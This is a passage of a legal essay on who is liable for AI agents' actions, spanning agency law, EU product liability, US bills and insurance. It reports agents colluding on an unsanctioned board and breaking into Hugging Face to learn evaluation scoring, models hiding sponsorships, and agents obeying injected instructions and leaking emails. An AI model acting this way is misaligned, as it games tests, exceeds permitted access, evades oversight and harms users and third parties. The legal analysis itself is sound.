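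The argument succeeds against the objection from opacity. A human headhunter is still an employer's agent even if the employer has no idea why he prefers certain candidates.

It is weaker on what counts as control. The power to cancel a service or ignore its output cannot be enough, because a credit-rating firm would then be the agent of every bank that consulted it. Comment f supplies a better criterion, the right to give "interim instructions" after the relationship has begun. An employer that could order Workday, halfway through a recruitment round, to stop giving weight to graduation dates would have the control of a principal, while one that could only turn the feature off would look like a customer. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument, made in its filings, that the applicants' claims differ too much for a group action because each customer switches on and configures the challenged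 features. That argument may hurt Workday on the question of control, since the more a customer can configure, the stronger the evidence that it has control.

Chang's way of separating agents from mere suppliers also conflicts with the control requirement in § 1.01. Chang treats a supplier as an agent when its product carries "decisional weight", as when recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations. But an employer has least control over a vendor that effectively makes the whole decision. Lin's reasoning makes more sense as a rule about delegation: when employers hand over a job they used to do themselves, discrimination law should apply to whoever now does it. California took that approach in regulations of October 2025. The definition Chang quotes describes an agent as a person who acts for an employer to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", and it does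 not require control. On that reading, *Mobley* is important for discrimination law but offers little guidance on whether the user of a booking program controls it.

Chang also claims that an unused right of control meets the stricter test in § 7.07. This is harder to defend, because the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit has contrasted the "minimal level of control" that makes a party an agent with the "much more significant and intrusive" control that makes it an employee. Mobley doesn't depend on this claim, because the statutes make an agent directly liable whether or not it is also an employee.

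### Acts beyond authority

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman raises a different objection, that agency law fails when an AI system acts beyond its authority. But apparent authority or later adoption of the act can still bind the principal, and respondeat superior can make an employer liable even for an act it had forbidden. Only the last resort, a claim against the agent personally, fails. Chesterman's objection is strongest when no principal did anything to make the unauthorised act look authorised.

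Software interfaces can prevent some of those acts. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a historian asks an AI agent to get any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing algorithms have pushed up to $24 million, and tries to buy it. The shop's interface passes the request to her card company, which declines it because it exceeds her credit limit. A human agent who ignored his instructions could have signed a contract for the book, and the law could only have penalised him afterwards.

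But the card company set its credit limit to protect itself, and that limit is a poor guide to what a customer wants to spend. With a $10,000 limit, her card would have paid for the $6,000 ticket. An interface can enforce only limits that somebody has set and a computer can check, which rules out "don't pay a silly price". Some AI agents also bypass purpose-built interfaces. Desai and Riedl mention OpenClaw, which can run any command its user could type into her own computer.

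In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* (2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball proposes that users be responsible for what their AI agents do, as they are for other tools, unless the software wildly violates the scope of its "employment". A court would work out that scope from the developer's user agreement, the user's prompt and perhaps the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. An AI agent told to book a flight would exceed its scope if it kidnapped an airline executive's son to get the ticket. Ball admits that less absurd cases would depend on the facts.

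This has an advantage over the traditional test because a court can read a prompt without speculating about what a program intended. But different people write the three documents. In the ticket case, the prompt sets a $600 limit, while the user agreement might make the user responsible for checking every purchase. If the agreement prevailed, developers could word it to avoid liability. The prompt should normally take priority because it is the only one of the three that the user wrote, and a system prompt should not count against a user who could not see it. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would at least improve the evidence. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require users' authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and AI agents to keep records of their actions.

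### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody was quite sure who is liable when no human ordered the attack. OpenAI is at least an obvious candidate in this case, because it was the developer, the deployer and the user.

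OpenAI could stop the evaluation and decide how the agents worked, so the right of control and control of manner and means present little difficulty, but scope is harder. Suppose a security firm tells an employee to attack a practice network, and he breaks into another company to find the marking scheme. He is trying to do well at the task his employer set, which suggests he is still at work. But a firm that sets a test wants an honest result, so he is hardly serving its purposes. A court could decide either way. If it applied Yao's log questions, it would probably connect the act to the assigned goal. Ball would probably see a wild violation and look to the developer rather than the user, but here the developer is also OpenAI.

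California's suit of 16 November 2026 avoids the problem by targeting OpenAI's own conduct. It alleges, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim doesn't require the AI agents to be anyone's employees. The nearest equivalents in the law on principals are claims for negligently selecting or supervising an agent, which Gabison and Xian (2025) apply to AI in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. These claims can succeed even if the agent acted outside the scope of employment, but the plaintiff has to prove that the principal was careless. Respondeat superior would add to California's case only if OpenAI's safeguards turned out to have been reasonable. OpenAI is unlikely to succeed by blaming the software's independence, because AB 316, a California statute that Yao discusses, bars anyone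 who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

### Shadow principals

The companies behind an AI agent and the person using it usually have different interests. Lee calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents because their influence over the agents' behaviour is persistent and extensive, but largely hidden and never complete. Cheong and colleagues also count among the parties that influence an agent the firms that host the model and outsiders who plant instructions in documents the agent reads.

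Agency law has rules for more than one principal. Section 3.16 allows two or more people to appoint the same agent for the same matter as coprincipals, as when a brother and sister hire one estate agent to sell a house they have inherited. The siblings know about each other and want the same sale. A user has not agreed to be a coprincipal with the developer of her flight-booking program, and only she wants to travel.

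An agent can serve principals whose interests conflict, but only with the informed consent of all of them. To give that consent for an AI agent, a user would have to understand instructions she cannot see, and she would have to consent again whenever the developer retrained the model or the deployer rewrote the system prompt. The companies would also need to know enough about each user's interests to give their own informed consent. Clicking "I agree" on the terms of service would not make the user's consent informed.

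Subagency is a better fit. Under § 3.15, an agent with authority to do so can appoint a subagent for part of the job, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a user engages a travel service that relies on another company's model, treating the model developer as a subagent would let her hold the travel service responsible for both companies' conduct. But a subagent must also act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control, which conflicts with how AI developers rank instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites OpenAI's Model Specification of February 2025, which describes how its models should behave. It puts the platform's instructions first, those of the developer building on it second and the user's third. A human agent who adopted that ranking would breach his duty to his client.

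### A $450 offer and a $425 one

Riedl and Desai give an example of how this ranking can cost a user money. A user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and pays $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed her instruction, and she may never learn that she lost $25. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty, and she could claim any secret commission from him.

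Current models have behaved this way in experiments. Cheong and colleagues report a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 models on commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the system prompt told them to. Omission and selective presentation were enough to do this without an outright lie. The study did not measure how many deployers take advantage of this behaviour.

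AI agents also obey people who have no claim to be their principals. As Cheong and colleagues describe it, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) documented AI agents that disclosed 124 emails, containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers, after someone other than the owner made the request sound urgent. Others followed hostile instructions in a document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and sent unauthorised emails. One agent complied with a stranger even though it had recognised that it should consult its owner first.

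Cheong and colleagues treat this as a failure of loyalty, but the comparison with the shopping agent is misleading because nobody bribed these agents. They had no secure way to tell their owner from anyone else, and a model processes a stranger's text in the same way as its owner's. Agency law already treats the stranger as a third party, and a human assistant taken in by a confidence trick has been careless rather than disloyal. The remedy is better security. Desai and Riedl's approach works well for this, because a mail server can be set to withhold messages until the owner has authenticated the request. Their approach helps much less with the $450 purchase, because the deployer itself gave the instruction.

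According to The Regulatory Review, Lee would adapt agency law by reworking existing fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to take account of developers, because courts now have no clear basis for imposing some of those duties on them. Desai and Riedl would have developers train loyalty into the models. The two ideas are compatible, but training alone gives the overcharged shopper no claim to her $25. A legal duty on developers and deployers not to profit secretly from her purchases would give her one, even if the AI agent remained a tool.

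A ban on secret profits would not cover everything that shadow principals do. Riedl and Desai also imagine a shopping agent that picks a more expensive seller because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the model acquired in training. Nobody takes a commission, but the user pays extra for a cause she may not support. In either case, the agent could show her both prices, explain its preference and let her choose. This would be far easier than getting informed consent from everyone who has influenced the program.

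## Product liability and insurance as alternatives

Product liability avoids several of these difficulties because it treats an AI agent as something a company made and sold. Someone burned by a faulty kettle has to show that it was defective and that the defect burned her. She doesn't have to show that the kettle agreed to anything, that it is a legal person or that one particular company was directing it, and more than one company can be liable.

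Product liability appeals to critics who think lawyers exaggerate how new AI agents are. A contributor to Lawfare argues that AI agents have more in common with ordinary products than most people think, and that negligence and product liability law need only targeted adjustments to cover them. Yao would also apply the usual rules on defects and warnings wherever someone uses the software purely as a tool. Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for the companies that develop the underlying models. The choice matters because strict product liability can make a developer pay for a defect even if it was careful, whereas negligence liability requires carelessness.

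### Directive (EU) 2024/2853

The European Union is about to try strict liability for software on a large scale. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither the old rules nor the new. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

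A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many states are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

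To see how the directive works, suppose a German company sells a home assistant under its own brand, and the assistant is built on an American developer's model. The assistant deletes ten years of family photographs while tidying a customer's computer.

The assistant is a product under the directive, which now covers software whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software counted. The directive doesn't cover mere information, such as the content of an e-book, or free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

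Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, refer to what the public at large is entitled to expect. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. Under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A warning that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes would not by itself make an unsafe design safe.

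The customer can sue the German company, because a business that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer. She can also sue the American developer if its model was the defective component. Each is liable to her for the whole loss, and they can divide it between themselves afterwards. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable as well. If she can't identify any responsible company established in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. This is an advantage over agency law, where she would first have to work out whose agent the assistant was.

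The claimant also needs evidence, but the companies hold the logs. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order them to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require them to present technical material in a form she can understand.

She still has to prove the defect, the loss and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Deleting photographs that nobody asked it to delete looks like an obvious malfunction. If the case is less obvious and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't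 have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Courts will have to decide how much difficulty is excessive. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

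A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. That exemption doesn't apply if the defect was caused by software, updates or missing safety updates under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its AI agent can rarely rely on it. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a security flaw made the product defective. The customer's own fault can reduce it, for instance if she neglected to install an update. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to her in its terms of service.

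She can recover the cost of restoring the photographs, but if she has a free backup, she may have no material loss to claim. If the assistant also deleted files she used for work, she gets nothing for those.

### Money, discrimination and leaked emails

Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for these. A recital in the European Union's official text adds that pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage to property or data), privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

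The user with the $6,000 ticket has suffered a purely financial loss. Nobody was hurt, no property was damaged and her files are intact, so the directive gives her no claim for the $5,400 she never meant to spend. The airline couldn't claim either, because it is a company. American law would probably leave her in the same position, because most states have an "economic loss rule" that keeps purely financial losses out of product liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that such losses would fall on customers who give an AI agent their login details. Agency law, by contrast, has rules for deciding whether she or the airline bears the loss.

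Product liability would also do little for a rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley. An applicant who developed depression after a hundred automated rejections could perhaps claim for the illness, but would have to show that the screening software was unsafe rather than unfair. Mobley's argument that Workday is the employers' agent avoids this requirement because it relies on discrimination statutes.

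The directive would also exclude Hugging Face's losses from the break-in, because Hugging Face is a company. It would exclude leaked emails too, because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts data. Other laws may help in these cases. But booking, buying, negotiating and screening mostly put money and opportunities at risk, so the directive leaves out much of the harm that AI agents are likely to do. Between March and May 2026, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, brought lawyers together to consider who should bear the loss when an AI agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. Product liability does not settle that question for purely financial losses.

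### When is a mistake a defect?

Even for physical harm, "defect" is hard to apply to a system that errs unpredictably. A kettle that shocks its owner usually has either a manufacturing flaw that other kettles of the same model lack or a design flaw that they share. An AI agent may do a task correctly 9,999 times and then delete the wrong folder the next time, with no change to its code.

One view is that the deletion itself shows the defect, because nobody expects a tidying program to destroy photographs. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports this. The other view is that the public is entitled to expect only a low error rate. If human assistants delete the wrong folder once in 1,000 tasks, software that does so once in 10,000 is safer. The directive's text doesn't settle which view is correct.

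A claimant would often do better to point to a missing safeguard. If an AI assistant wrongly deleted a user's files, for example, it could have asked first or kept the files for thirty days. Omitting such a simple precaution looks like a defect whatever the error rate. The case is harder when an AI agent gives dangerous medical advice less often than doctors do and nobody knows a better design. A court might treat the bad advice as a defect or as an unavoidable risk of a safe product.

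The developer might also use the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge then available. Developers know that their models make unpredictable mistakes, so they can hardly call that tendency undiscoverable, but they could still argue that a particular failure was undiscoverable. States may depart from this defence, so the outcome may vary between them. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

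Agency law has the same problem. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in software. Asking whether a reasonable human assistant would have deleted the folder is easier than asking what safety the public may expect, but it would hold the software to a human standard in tasks where it may fail in quite different ways than people do.

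### Other liability laws

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. These could have included discrimination claims where national law allowed them, so the directive might have helped the job applicant. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

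Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants a law that also covers testing and development, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps that the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies behind a system. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied in the parliamentary debate that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Her reply is weak on compensation, because the Act imposes duties on companies but gives victims no right to damages.

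US state courts made most of the country's product liability law, and they have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims go ahead so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

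The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft when Transformer described it in December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims might then not have to argue that a model was defective. The draft would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but perhaps not a user whose own AI agent overspends, because that user is not a third party. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to impose criminal as well as civil liability on the makers and users of advanced models.

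California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower than any of these. It rules out only the autonomy defence, so a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. It also creates no new claim, so a plaintiff needs some other legal basis for suing.

### What insurance can add

A successful claim is worth little if the liable company cannot pay. Insurance can cover the claim, and it can also give a judgment-proof company a reason to be careful.

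A firm with only $5,000 has too little at stake to pay $2,000 for a safety check, even if the check would remove a 10% chance of a $100,000 award against it. If the law required the firm to carry $100,000 of insurance, an insurer would charge at least $10,000 without the check and very little with it. The firm would therefore save roughly $8,000 by making the check, even after paying for it. The insurer could also set conditions, such as a spending limit or human approval for any purchase above $1,000.

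This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm made the check. If it can't, it has to charge firms that check and firms that don't the same premium, so a firm saves $2,000 by skipping the check. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that insurance makes people less careful because someone else pays. Insurers can reduce it by auditing firms, getting access to their logs and making them bear a share of each loss.

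Insurers also need claims data to set prices. They have records of millions of car accidents but few claims involving AI agents, and developers replace their models so often that last year's claims are a poor guide to this year's risk. The directive may slowly help, because it requires states to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database.

Correlated losses are harder to deal with. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $13 million. If the firms all use the same model and one bad update makes them all fail, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100. Few insurers could survive that year on premiums set for the average.

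Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover, and others by selling it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for AI tools that perform worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not have covered Air Canada's loss over its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, because one wrong answer doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

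The European directive raises further doubts about whether existing insurance policies are adequate. It does not require anyone to buy insurance, and it forbids states from capping a company's liability. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns of gaps in businesses' cover.

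Liability insurance depends on a rule about who is liable, because a policy pays only when the policyholder owes someone compensation. If the developer owes nothing for the $6,000 ticket, its insurer owes nothing either. Insurance can replace a liability rule only if it pays whether or not anyone is liable. The user could in principle insure herself against overspending by her AI agent, much as travellers insure against cancellation, or a state could set up a compensation fund. Article 8 of the directive allows such funds where nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent, though only for the kinds of damage the directive covers and preferably without public money. But a fund that charges every developer the same amount gives none of them a reason to build a safer product.

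### When nobody can be found

In an abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, Shruti Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into those that a single firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She applies five doctrines to each group: agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability and enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the harm its activities cause.

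All five fail for AI agents whose developer and deployer nobody can identify, because there is nobody to hold responsible. Suppose a stranger downloads a free model, removes its safeguards and leaves it running on a rented server under a false name. A court would have no principal to hold liable under agency law and nobody whose care it could examine in negligence. The European directive fails too, because it exempts free software released outside a commercial activity and the victim can't find the person who modified it. The problem therefore extends beyond agency law. In Rajagopalan's view, legal personhood for the AI agent wouldn't solve it either, because a court would still have no representative to deal with and no way to stop the activity.

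Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the system's life, and suspension. Together they are meant to let a court find a responsible human, make that person pay and halt the activity. Insurance would be part of the financial responsibility layer, as it is for lorries, whose operators must show that they can pay for accidents before they may use the road.

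The weakness of registration is that the stranger with the rented server won't register. Aircraft are hard to hide and need somewhere to land, whereas anyone can copy software in private. Registration would therefore depend on banks, shops and cloud providers turning unregistered AI agents away. They have some reason to do so, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan already blocks AI agents that use its customers' login details. A bank could instead admit agents that have a registered owner and enough insurance. That would work for an AI agent used to buy a plane ticket, but it wouldn't stop one that breaks into computer systems.
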